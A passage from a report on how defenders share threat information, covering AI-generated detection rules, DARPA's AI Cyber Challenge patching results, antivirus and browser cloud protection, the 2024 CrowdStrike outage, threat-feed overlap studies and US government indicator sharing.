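- A second language model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or flag harmless requests.
- The system tries the rule on a sample of up to five billion records of real traffic. It has to match between 10 and 500 internet addresses, of which more than 70% must already have a bad reputation. (Rules that inspect the body of a request skip this check.)
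- A security engineer reviews it.

In a comparison on 50 flaws, adding the second model's judgement and feedback cut by 67% the number of bad rules that flagged harmless traffic, with no loss of good ones. But the second model is far from reliable. Given a good rule and a bad one, it scores the good one higher about 75% of the time. When Garg and colleagues compared its reasoning with that of experts on nine rules, its reasoning matched theirs on six and was overconfident on the other three.

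RuleForge would be poorly suited to detecting an attacker's first strikes. It collects descriptions of new flaws once a week, and only after someone has published them in the right format. If an attacker's reach doubles daily, a week's wait could mean 128 times as many victims. An attack that has so far come from three unfamiliar addresses also cannot pass the traffic check. Amazon has good reason to be this strict, since a careless rule would label ordinary customers as attackers, but the evidence needed to show that a rule is safe often appears only after the attack has spread.

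### Training a shared detector without pooling data

Federated learning offers a way to share what defenders have learned without writing a rule at all. Several organisations train copies of the same detection model, each on its own logs. They send the resulting changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns an improved model to everyone. With n organisations, the usual formula is

w = Σ (dₖ/D) × wₖ

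where wₖ is the set of numbers that defines organisation k's model after local training, dₖ is the amount of data it trained on, and D is the total for all of them. The logs never leave the building. This would ease the worry about exposing private information, though it is sometimes possible to reconstruct training data from the changes themselves.

The method is better suited to learning common patterns than to warning others of a new attack. If the first hospital and the other sixty train a detector together on equal amounts of data, and only the first has seen the attack, its update gets a weight of one in sixty-one in the first round. More rounds would strengthen the update's effect, but each takes time, and someone at the hospital first has to label the activity as hostile. The others also have no simple way to check a change to a million numbers, as they could with a self-certifying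 alert, which includes a test that each recipient can run. Participants therefore have to trust one another or find some other defence against a member who submits harmful changes.

### Automatic patches

A patch can permanently close a flaw, even to attacks that no filter or rule anticipated. The largest test of automatic patching so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025. In the final, which Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse in *SoK*, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source programs for flaws and repairing them. Most of the flaws were artificial, planted by the organisers. Each team had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and nobody could intervene once the systems were running.

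ARPA-H co-sponsored the event, and its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws in total, which means the systems found 86% and patched 68%. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%, according to DARPA. After the final, DARPA reported that patching took 45 minutes on average and that each successful task cost about $152.

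Forty-five minutes is negligible against an attacker that doubles daily, but Slammer had reached almost every vulnerable machine well before that.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. The first announcement listed 18 such flaws and 11 patches, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs. The systems had patched none of the six flaws found in C, the language used for much of the software that computers depend on most.

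The share of correct patches varied widely between teams, which the combined totals don't show. About 84% of the winning team's patches and 79% of the runner-up's were correct. Two other teams managed only 32% and 23%, largely because they submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks. One team got every patch right, probably in part because it filtered them strictly and submitted fewer.

Automatic tests missed many wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools the inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked for repairs. Among the patches that passed every automatic test, experts found that 38% from one tool and 46% from the other were wrong. Some prevented the crash without removing its cause, for instance by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of repetitions. Another stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges.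 *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers checked the competitors' patches by hand after the event, so the success rates also depend on human review.

Reliability was as much of an obstacle as skill. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems, and another team's system stopped early when it ran out of memory. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found all seven systems largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects. Models have improved a great deal since the competition, but better models alone do not prevent failures such as running out of disk space.

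### Which steps still wait for people

AI has shortened description, the third of the five steps, more than any other. Given a report or a published flaw, a model can draft a rule that an expert would otherwise have to spend time writing. Vigilante already passed warnings on quickly without AI.

Vigilante detects attacks automatically, but only when a program misuses data from the network. AutoSigma and RuleForge work only from what others have already noticed and published, so they do not shorten the two weeks that a typical intruder in Mandiant's cases went undetected.

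Telling real alerts from false ones also remains difficult. The AI Cyber Challenge included a small test of this, with 13 warnings from code-checking tools, eight real and five false. Two systems that relied on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 right. Three others mainly looked for an input that triggered the reported flaw. Two of these made no mistakes but gave only eight answers between them, and the third wrongly confirmed two false warnings. A working attack is good evidence that a warning is real, but failing to find one does not prove the warning false, so a person would still have to check the unresolved warnings. Deciding whether a colleague's late-night login is an attack may also be harder than judging these warnings about possible flaws in code.

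People are most reluctant to give up control of the last step, applying the protection. A Vigilante filter needs no reviewer because it blocks only messages that could hijack the program. AI-written rules and patches have no such guarantee, so Amazon's engineers review every rule. Defenders have time for such a review when an attack doubles once a day, but against anything close to Slammer's speed they would have to apply the protection automatically and review it afterwards.

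## Automatic networks already in daily use

Security companies already run networks that use an attack on one customer to protect the others, usually without waiting for anyone to approve the response. Antivirus programs, web browsers and email services send reports to their makers' cloud servers, and the makers use those reports to block the same file, website or message for every other customer.

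### How an antivirus cloud judges a file

Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) and Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describe how the antivirus program built into Windows handles an unfamiliar file:

1. Models on the customer's own computer examine the file. They settle the vast majority of cases.
2. If they are unsure, the program sends a description of the file to the cloud, which can answer within milliseconds.
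3. If the cloud is also unsure, it tells the computer to lock the file and upload a copy. More models examine the copy within seconds.
4. The cloud runs the copy in a sandbox, a sealed-off machine, and records what it does. This takes minutes.

Once the cloud has classed a file as malicious, it needs only the fingerprint from another customer's computer to order a block.

The ransomware Bad Rabbit went through all four stages on 24 October 2017. At 11:17 a.m. a user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like an update to the Flash video player. Microsoft's cloud service requested a copy, and its best model estimated an 81.6% probability of malware. By default, Microsoft blocked files only at 90% or above, to avoid stopping legitimate programs, so the ransomware ran. The sandbox results raised the probability to 90.7%, and the cloud service blocked the file when a tenth customer downloaded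 it at 11:31. By then, nine people in Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Bulgaria had become victims.

Customers willing to accept more false positives could choose a lower threshold, which Microsoft acknowledges could have saved the first victim. A latency of 14 minutes is only about 1% of the doubling time for an attack that doubles daily, but it would have been too slow against Slammer. The block also relied on the file's fingerprint, so if every victim had received a slightly different file, the cloud might have had to analyze each one from scratch.

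Defenders did better in other outbreaks. An Emotet malware campaign reached its first target, in North Carolina, at 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018 and tried more than a thousand others in the next half hour. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) reports that Defender protected all the targets. A month later, according to Microsoft's account in Windows Central's *Windows Defender halted 'massive' malware campaign this week, Microsoft says*, Defender took milliseconds to begin blocking Dofoil, malware that installed cryptocurrency miners.

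Microsoft chose which incidents to publish. The Bad Rabbit account is unusually useful because it includes the nine infections, but a vendor cannot publish a timeline of an attack its product never detected.

### Websites and email

Browsers use a similar arrangement against phishing, in which fake websites trick people into giving away passwords and other details. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google's Safe Browsing service, which keeps a list of dangerous sites. Chrome's standard protection used to check each site against a copy of the list on the user's device, which it refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) found that by March 2024 most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, so many disappeared before Chrome updated its copy.

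Chrome now checks sites against Google's servers in real time. It first checks whether the site is already known to be safe. If not, it turns the web address into a fingerprint, shortens and encrypts the fingerprint, and sends it to a separate privacy server. Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* explains that this server passes it to Safe Browsing without anything that identifies the user. Safe Browsing returns the full fingerprints of any dangerous sites that match the shortened one, and Chrome shows a warning if one of them matches the site's full fingerprint. Google expected this to block 25% more phishing attempts, according to the technology news site 9to5Google.

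Mail filters need no software on the recipient's computer, because every message passes through the provider's servers first. A large provider may handle mail for thousands of organisations. It can compare a message's sender, links and attachments with those it has seen elsewhere, and it also learns from users' spam reports. Once it recognises a campaign, it can hold back the remaining copies, and some services also remove copies already delivered.

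### Hours between the first victim and the first block

Independent measurements of phishing show much longer delays than Microsoft reports for malware. Many phishing pages load images from the website of the company they imitate, or send victims there afterwards, so the real company can see some of the visits. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a large financial company's records of these visits to follow a year of attacks from October 2018, which drew 4.8 million visits from the company's customers.

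The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Nearly nine hours passed before anyone in the anti-phishing industry detected it, and by then it had drawn in 63% of its victims. Browser warnings then reduced attacks to about 72% of their earlier effectiveness one hour after detection and about 44% after two hours. The warnings reached their full effect after seven hours, and from then on the figure was below 10%.

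Part of the difference comes from who does the detecting. Defender examines a file on the computer under attack, whereas anti-phishing services often send automated visitors to suspicious sites. Most modern phishing sites try to recognise these visitors and show them a harmless page. The attackers have learned to avoid the detectors, which is not possible in the simple worm models.

Email filters have a similar problem. Only 4% of the phishing emails that Oest and colleagues matched to a website contained the address of the final page. The rest led there through other addresses, so a filter that listed the dangerous page might still miss the link. A day after detection, new emails had become less common, but people were still opening links in old ones.

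The study covers one company's customers, and the method could pick up only about 39% of the known web hosts imitating that company. It also predates Chrome's live checks, which should shorten the wait between detection and warning but would not reduce the nine hours before detection.

Google's finding that most unsafe sites last under ten minutes and the study's average attack length of 21 hours can both be true, because the figures cover different periods and count different things. A typical site may attract few people, whereas the largest 10% of attacks in the study accounted for 89% of victims, and some of these stayed online for as long as nine months. Average detection time can therefore be short even when the most skilled attackers are barely disrupted.

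Even a late warning was useful to the financial company. Fraudulent transactions came an average of five days after a victim's visit, which left time to secure the account. The researchers' system protected tens of thousands of accounts this way.

### Why one vendor is faster than many organisations

A vendor's network avoids most of the delays that slow sharing between organisations. The same company owns the software at both ends, so it doesn't need a common format or have to persuade a partner. Customers agree to send data when they install the product or switch on cloud protection, so no lawyer has to approve each report. The product can also act on what it receives, so when the tenth customer downloaded Bad Rabbit, nobody there had to read a warning and decide what to do.

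Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the American security company CrowdStrike, compared the result to "community immunity" in testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2024. He was there to apologise for a faulty update that CrowdStrike had sent over the same network two months earlier. He said the company collects trillions of events a day, and that a breach it stops at one customer becomes a defence for all of them. This fairly describes how the network should work, but Meyers offered no measurement of how often it works that way.

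### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty detection update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, roughly a hundred times as many as the Slammer worm was known to have infected. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and emergency call systems failed. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

The update contained new rules for spotting attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rule format, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing 21st value. One of the new rules required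 a particular value there, so the software tried to read past the end of its list. Because the software was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

Several checks could have prevented this:

- When CrowdStrike built the software, nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values.
- The software did not check whether a value existed before trying to read it.
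- The automated tests all accepted anything in the last field.
- The program that approved new rules wrongly assumed that the software would supply 21 values.
- CrowdStrike had tried out the first rule of this type in a test environment in March, but did not do the same with the new ones.
- The update went to all customers in one session.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, beginning with its own staff. It treated detection rules differently because they had to keep up with attackers, and it sent out 10 to 12 rule updates a day. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that it withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Withdrawing it did not fix computers that had already crashed, and at first people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

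Congressman Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had also crashed customers' computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages, adding automatic recovery and moving code out of the kernel.

### What staged release costs in speed

CrowdStrike now sends detection updates to its own computers first, then to customers who choose early access, and then to everyone else. It watches for problems at each stage and can withdraw the update before it goes further. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software can now detect when a computer keeps crashing and switch it to a safe mode.

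Customers can also wait longer. CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy*, a settings reference, lists delays from zero to 72 hours after general release. Customers can stop new versions of most kinds of update. Meyers warned that those who wait go without the latest threat intelligence. He told the House that CrowdStrike cannot override their choice in an emergency, so a hospital that had chosen a three-day delay would have to change the setting itself.

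How much a delay matters depends on the attacker. As an illustration, suppose that every customer waits equally long and the attack keeps growing exponentially until protection arrives:

| Added delay | Victims if the attack doubles daily | Victims if it doubles hourly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3% more | 2 times as many |
| 4 hours | 12% more | 16 times as many |
| 24 hours | 2 times as many | Almost every available target |
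| 72 hours | 8 times as many | Almost every available target |

Delaying a new rule by a few hours for testing would do little harm against the slower attack but a great deal against the faster one. Testing doesn't always have to take hours, though. The July update crashed a computer the next time Windows reported the kind of activity that the new rule covered, so a short trial on a few machines would probably have exposed the fault. Subtler errors, such as a rule that blocks one hospital's rarely used laboratory program, could take days to appear.

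One way to reduce the conflict is to limit the damage a hasty update can do. Microsoft spends weeks testing monthly changes to Defender's business version, because they may affect the kernel. It issues detection updates up to several times a day, too often for the same process. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* explains that these updates therefore run only outside the kernel, where an error is less likely to crash the computer. Microsoft still releases them gradually and can correct problems through the cloud within minutes.

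A cloud verdict like the one on Bad Rabbit can take effect even faster, since the customer's computer looks it up and needs no new rules. It is also easy to reverse. Its speed and reversibility make it better suited to a fast attack than a rule every machine has to install, although a mistaken verdict on a popular program could still stop work in thousands of offices.

Other vendors are moving in the same direction, partly because Microsoft requires it. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires the company's security partners to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft also made a set of Windows functions generally available that let security products watch and block activity from outside the kernel. CrowdStrike plans to support them in early 2027, according to Microsoft's *What's next*, but describes them as an addition to its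 kernel protection. It has argued that it still needs kernel access because attackers operate there too. Some risk of another mass crash will therefore remain.

### Who is left outside

When a vendor discovers a threat, it protects only its own customers. CrowdStrike, the largest vendor of security software for computers and servers in 2023, had only 17.7% of the market. If the sixty hospitals in the earlier example bought their products in the same proportions, a discovery by CrowdStrike would directly protect about eleven of them. The real number could well be lower for small hospitals, since CrowdStrike's customers include 298 of the 500 largest American companies. Rival vendors would not necessarily protect the rest, because vendors' threat feeds overlap very little.

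Browser protection reaches more people because it is free and on by default. Browsers that use Safe Browsing accounted for 81% of the victim traffic that Oest and colleagues recorded. Other gaps are harder to close. Some customers switch off cloud protection, some machines are offline when a warning goes out, and many medical scanners and industrial controllers cannot run ordinary security software.

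These networks are weak against attacks that use stolen passwords, as Vigilante was. Meyers named such identity-based attacks among the methods attackers increasingly use to avoid detection.

If every defender used the same product, each discovery would reach all of them, but they would also share the same blind spots and faulty updates. The July update did not harm Mac or Linux computers, and Congressman Bennie Thompson used the hearing to call for a greater variety of vendors. Vendors could keep their separate software and share discoveries, but they would then have to agree on formats, permission and trust, as any other organisations would.

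## Measurements of threat feeds and sharing communities

Rival vendors and other organisations exchange many of their discoveries through threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. A hospital can load a feed into its firewall and block every address on it. This helps only if the feed lists the attacker's address before the attack, and it does harm if the feed lists addresses that the hospital needs. Researchers have measured how often each happens.

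### How to compare two feeds

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, defines six measures. Below, A, B and C are feeds, |A| is the number of indicators in A, and A \ B is the set of indicators in A but not in B.

- Volume is |A|, counted over the period of the study.
- Differential contribution is the share of A that B lacks, or |A \ B| / |A|.
- Exclusive contribution is the share of A that every other feed lacks, or |A \ (B ∪ C ∪ …)| / |A|.
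- Latency is the time between an indicator's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in this one.
- Accuracy is the share of A that belongs there. Nobody has a complete list of harmless addresses, so researchers collect a set W of addresses that clearly should not be in the feed. Accuracy is then at most |A \ W| / |A|.
- Coverage is the share of everything a feed is meant to list that it does list. If T is the full set, this is |A ∩ T| / |T|, but T is usually unknown.

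Suppose feed A lists 100 addresses, feed B lists 40, and 10 are in both. B lacks 90% of A's addresses, and A lacks 75% of B's. A hospital that already has A would gain 30 new addresses by adding B. If five of the addresses that only A lists belong to popular websites, A's accuracy is at most 95%. If attackers are using 1,000 addresses and the other entries are all correct, the two feeds together cover 125 of them, or 12.5%.

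Suppose an address appears in feed A on Monday and in feed B on Thursday. Its latency, counted from its first appearance in either feed, is zero in A and three days in B. But the attacker may have been using the address for a week before Monday, so this latency can be much shorter than alert latency, which starts with the first hostile act.

### What 55 feeds contained

Li and colleagues collected data from 47 address feeds and 8 file-fingerprint feeds between December 2017 and July 2018. The feeds came from public blocklists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of companies shared what they had seen. The researchers grouped the address feeds by activity, such as scanning (searching the internet for vulnerable machines), guessing passwords or sending spam.

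Most indicators appeared in only one feed, including 73% of the scanning addresses, 88% of the password-guessing addresses and more than 97% of the addresses in the other categories. In six of the eight fingerprint feeds, more than 95% of the fingerprints appeared in no other feed. The largest, from Facebook, held 944,257 fingerprints and shared almost none with the other seven. The address feeds had overlapped just as little in 2016.

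To measure coverage, the researchers needed a record of attacks that did not come from the feeds. They had one for scanning, because the University of California, San Diego, monitors a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Few people have a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so a computer that contacts many of them is probably scanning. The monitoring recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them. The feeds listed about 10% of the scanners that had tried more than 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day.

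The scanning feeds were also slow. The median delay between the telescope first recording an address and a feed listing it was one to three days for most feeds and almost nine days for one. The fingerprint feeds varied far more. In three, at least half the entries appeared by the day someone first uploaded the file to VirusTotal. In another, a quarter of entries appeared at least 1,680 days after the upload.

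Larger feeds were not consistently faster. One of the smallest scanning feeds, from a member of ThreatExchange, was about as fast as feeds that added ten times as many addresses a day, and it listed more than 10% of its addresses before the telescope detected them. This is encouraging for pooling because small contributors are sometimes first to detect a threat.

False positives were common enough to make automatic blocking risky. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 included addresses belonging to popular websites such as GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. About 1.6% of the new entries in one paid malware feed belonged to content delivery networks, whose addresses serve many unrelated websites, so a hospital that blocked them could have lost access to services it relied on. 33 feeds contained addresses that were unreachable at the time. Some spam feeds list such addresses deliberately, but they don't belong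 in a feed of computers that supposedly tried to log in somewhere. These checks catch only obvious errors, so the real error rates could be higher.

The fingerprint feeds contained very few files known to be harmless, but the rest were harder to confirm as malicious. In a sample from Facebook's feed, at least one antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged 12% of the files. Another 50% were in VirusTotal but no product flagged them, and the remaining 37% were not in VirusTotal. Li and colleagues suggest that Facebook may face threats that most antivirus users don't, such as malicious browser extensions. If so, the feed was most valuable for the files that VirusTotal couldn't confirm as malicious.

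### Expensive feeds overlap just as little

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading paid threat-intelligence services. Such services charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences forbid customers to pass the data on, so one of the researchers became an intern at a customer's offices and analysed it there.

Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, only 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file fingerprints tied to these groups appeared in both feeds. The highest overlap for any group was 21%. Bouwman and colleagues matched indicators generously, treating each one as valid for 360 days.

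Of all the indicators that two vendors published on the same subjects over five months of 2018, 44 appeared in both feeds. These made up 13% of one vendor's list and 1.3% of the other's. The slower vendor was more than a month behind on these on average, though 44 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Four large public feeds listed 187,996 addresses in one of those months, and only 13 of the vendors' indicators were among them.

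Bouwman and colleagues quote a CrowdStrike director who argued that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all its infrastructure. A month's delay would undermine this, because the attacker could keep using the same server against another vendor's customers. Companies in the same sector may do better by talking to each other. The leader of a threat intelligence team at an oil and gas company told the researchers that the team quite often heard of threats sooner from its sector's networks than from its paid providers.

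### What public sources share in machine-readable form

The STIX format can carry detection rules and descriptions of an attacker's habits, which stay useful longer than a simple list of addresses, but few of those who share data publicly use it this way. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected 6.36 million different STIX objects that ten public sources released between October 2014 and April 2023. File fingerprints and web addresses made up more than 90% of the data. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a detection rule that a security product could apply. More than half contained information in ordinary prose, which somebody would have to extract before a machine could use it.

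The web addresses were shared reasonably promptly, with about 72% appearing in STIX data no later than the day they reached VirusTotal. File fingerprints took much longer, even for famous attacks. Only two of the ten sources listed the first known samples of Mirai, which hijacked internet-connected devices, and WannaCry, a ransomware worm. They listed the Mirai sample 43 and 55 days after VirusTotal first received it, and the WannaCry sample after 96 and 109 days. Later variants appeared sooner, after an average of 10 to 50 days depending on the source and the malware. By then the fingerprints were useful mainly for finding old infections.

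The ten sources released an average of 2,063 new objects a day, while the testing company AV-TEST registered more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of those programs are slight variations on one another and a single rule could catch thousands of them. However, the public sources mostly shared fingerprints, and a single fingerprint cannot catch thousands of variants.

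### What the low overlap implies

Only 4.1% of the STIX objects that Jin and colleagues collected were duplicates between providers, so a defender who added another provider would get mostly new material. Defenders who have seen almost entirely different things can learn a great deal from each other, so an optimistic interpretation is that they have hardly begun to benefit from pooling.

The same overlap can also indicate that the whole pool is small compared with all the threats that exist. Biologists use this reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and later catch a second batch. If 13% of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about 13% of all the fish.

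In Bouwman and colleagues' data, the larger vendor found 13% of the smaller vendor's indicators, and the smaller found 1.3% of the larger's. If each vendor was as likely to find one indicator as another, whether or not the other vendor had found it, the two together had found roughly 14% of all the indicators there were to find. The researchers did not make this estimate.

The 14% estimate could be too low or too high. Vendors mostly see attacks on their own customers, which reduces overlap even if each vendor covers its own customers well. The true figure would then be higher. But attackers who are good at hiding may escape both vendors, which would make the true figure lower.

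For scanning, the telescope data directly support the pessimistic view. Scanning feeds overlapped more than feeds in any other category, yet together they missed 98% of the scanners it observed. Scanning is a poor stand-in for serious attacks, though, because most of it is harmless to a well-maintained network. Feeds may also leave out minor scanners on purpose.

Both conclusions can be true. Combining two equally large feeds that barely overlap almost doubles coverage, but the total is still small if each feed covers only a small share of threats. In the worm model, doubling the share of detectors helps only about as much as cutting the delay by the time the worm takes to double. Against an attacker whose reach doubles daily, a month's delay in a feed would do far more harm than wider membership could offset.

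Low overlap may also occur because attackers use a fresh address for each victim, which is worse for defenders. Two feeds will then have nothing in common however thorough they are, and sharing the addresses will protect nobody. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this. In 37 of their 47 address feeds, more than 80% of the addresses appeared only once during the study. (Some feeds extend an existing entry when an address reappears, but the pattern was similar in feeds that recorded every sighting.) Against attackers who change addresses this often, a larger pool of addresses would be much less useful than a few good behavioural rules, which the public STIX sources mostly lacked.

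### A community of 4,000 volunteers

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition was a large test of whether many more contributors would find more threats. Security specialists from finance, healthcare, retail and other fields formed it during the pandemic and published a free list of malicious web domains. One volunteer told TechTarget that the aim was to help hospitals and other critical services. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, followed the group, which had more than 4,000 members and was the largest volunteer community of its kind known at the time.

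The coalition mostly repackaged information that the security industry already had. It checked submissions automatically with VirusTotal and set a high threshold for accepting them, which kept false positives low but also kept many of the members' own finds off the list. The list gradually filled with ordinary phishing and similar abuse, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of its domains were related to the pandemic.

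The volunteers added most with the small share of domains related to the pandemic, where they concentrated on a threat that the industry had not yet caught up with. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of all the domains on the list when the coalition added them, but only 25.1% of the pandemic-related ones.

The strict check probably excluded some of the coalition's most valuable reports. Few antivirus products will have flagged a domain that somebody has only just begun to use for fraud, so a rule that requires their agreement tends to favour old threats over new ones. The friend network that Nojiri and colleagues simulated had the same trade-off. Existing products could be even less likely to detect an AI's first attacks. A community meant to catch those attacks would need a way to share unconfirmed reports, perhaps labelled as such, so that recipients could watch for the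 activity without blocking it.

### AI agents that read social media

People often post about attacks on social media before anyone adds them to a threat feed. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (*TIBlender*, 2026) built a system of AI agents that collects these posts in many languages from X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord. It groups posts that seem to concern the same campaign, then looks up related domains, servers and software flaws. Two language models from different companies review the evidence separately, and the system publishes a report only if both approve.

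The system evaluated by Nakano and colleagues reduced 873,973 posts to 8,288 reports over 31 days in March and April 2026. They compared its indicators with six public feeds and found that 83.0% to 99.6% were missing, depending on the feed. The system reported attacks through a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Reader 33 hours before the flaw received its public CVE entry, and more than three and a half days before it appeared in a public feed. The system's longest lead over the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities was 13.4 days.

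Nakano and colleagues accept that the system, like the coalition's blocklist, will miss some real threats in exchange for fewer false alarms. Its output seems fairly clean. In a test on phishing and malware posts, antivirus products on VirusTotal later flagged at least 98% of the indicators that it took directly from the text. They did not flag 26% of the indicators that a simpler extraction tool produced from the same posts from X.

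The wide gap between this system and the public feeds can be read in the same two ways as before. It also shows that some of the delay in public feeds is avoidable, because the information was already on the open internet and software could assemble it within hours. But like AutoSigma and RuleForge, the system can save time only after somebody has noticed an attack and written about it. It might also pick up false reports, which an attacker could plant on the same platforms.

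### From a published warning to a blocked attack

Feed measurements show what defenders could have known. Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) linked this information more closely to real harm in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, which starts from 54 confirmed attacks on power companies, hospitals and other essential services between 2010 and 2024. For each attack, they looked for public material about the same software flaw, malware, attackers or infrastructure. They did the same for 12 comparison cases, mostly serious software flaws, for which no one reported a damaging attack within 180 days.

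Research published by leading security vendors was linked to 78% of the attacks, and adding alerts from the US government's computer emergency team raised this to 92.6%. Among the signals that appeared by the day of the attack, the median lead time was 23 days. The government alerts also help to tell a coming attack from routine news, since they matched none of the 12 comparison cases. The US vulnerability database had entries for 11 of those cases, so a new entry there is a poor sign that an attack will follow.

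These coverage figures are much higher than the 1.7% for scanning feeds, partly because the researchers counted reports about a gang's methods. One such report can be relevant to dozens of attacks, even if each uses new addresses. The selection of attacks also inflates the figures, because Emeksiz and colleagues included an attack only if some public signal had appeared by the day it happened, which leaves out every attack that came without warning. They also counted material published after an attack towards coverage. "Leading vendors" refers to about a dozen companies, whose publications are a lot for a small hospital to read.

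More importantly, all 54 attacks did damage, so the study leaves out every case in which a warning worked. US agencies published an advisory about the BlackCat ransomware gang's targeting of healthcare 64 days before the gang attacked the American company Change Healthcare in February 2024. Vendors had described the DarkSide gang 270 and 16 days before it attacked the Colonial Pipeline fuel network in 2021. Publication dates cannot show whether anyone at these companies read the reports, or whether reading them would have helped.

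Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a discovery in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, the source of the earlier figure that only 17% of vendors share intelligence. They sent mildly suspicious but harmless programs to 30 security vendors. Whenever a program ran, it contacted a web address containing a unique code, so the researchers could trace who had received the program or the address.

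Most vendors that analysed the program began within 30 minutes, but passing on the results often took hours or days. Four companies handled much of the redistribution, so a delay at one of them could hold up many others. Recipients usually acted on the information once it reached them. Blocklists typically added the domains within hours or a day or two, and taking a domain offline took about ten days. But much of the information was lost in sharing. On average, 27.5 vendors flagged the program as malicious, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted. A customer relying on address blocking would often have remained exposed to a threat that many vendors had already recognised.

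Real malware might have prompted a faster response. Even here, the researchers could see only that a domain was on a blocklist, not how many organisations used the list or whether any of them would have been a target.

Customers' use of feeds is even harder to observe. The 14 security professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed for the 2020 study used paid intelligence for much more than blocking, including staff training and business decisions. They valued small, carefully selected feeds because these took less of their analysts' time, and they worried much less about the attacks such feeds might miss. Vendors therefore have a stronger commercial reason to avoid false alarms than to catch a first strike that nobody has confirmed. The sample is small and mostly from large organisations, but smaller ones would have even less time to sort through doubtful alerts.

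Li and colleagues suggest that a company could record its own network traffic, investigate attacks independently of any feed, and then check which of them a feed would have caught. This would measure the feed's coverage, at least for that company. To find out how many attacks a feed prevents, researchers would also have to compare organisations that use it with similar ones that don't, which none of these studies did.

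## Who takes part in sharing programmes, and why many do not

Contributing is voluntary in most programmes, so a threat feed contains only what participants choose to share. Since 2016 the US government has offered Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a service that makes sharing free, automatic and legally protected. Its record gives some idea of how many organisations will join when cost, manual work and legal risk are no longer obstacles. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs AIS under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People in the field call the law CISA 2015, although the abbreviation has no connection with the agency's name.

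### AIS since 2016

The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits AIS every two years. The yearly figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The last column includes "defensive measures", such as detection rules.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared |
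|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% in four years. The number of indicators shared did not change at the same rate, because it depended on a couple of very large contributors. A federal body that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part, and the total dropped below one million in 2022. A private security platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of that year's public collection, which every participant can read, and 83% of the collection reserved for federal agencies.

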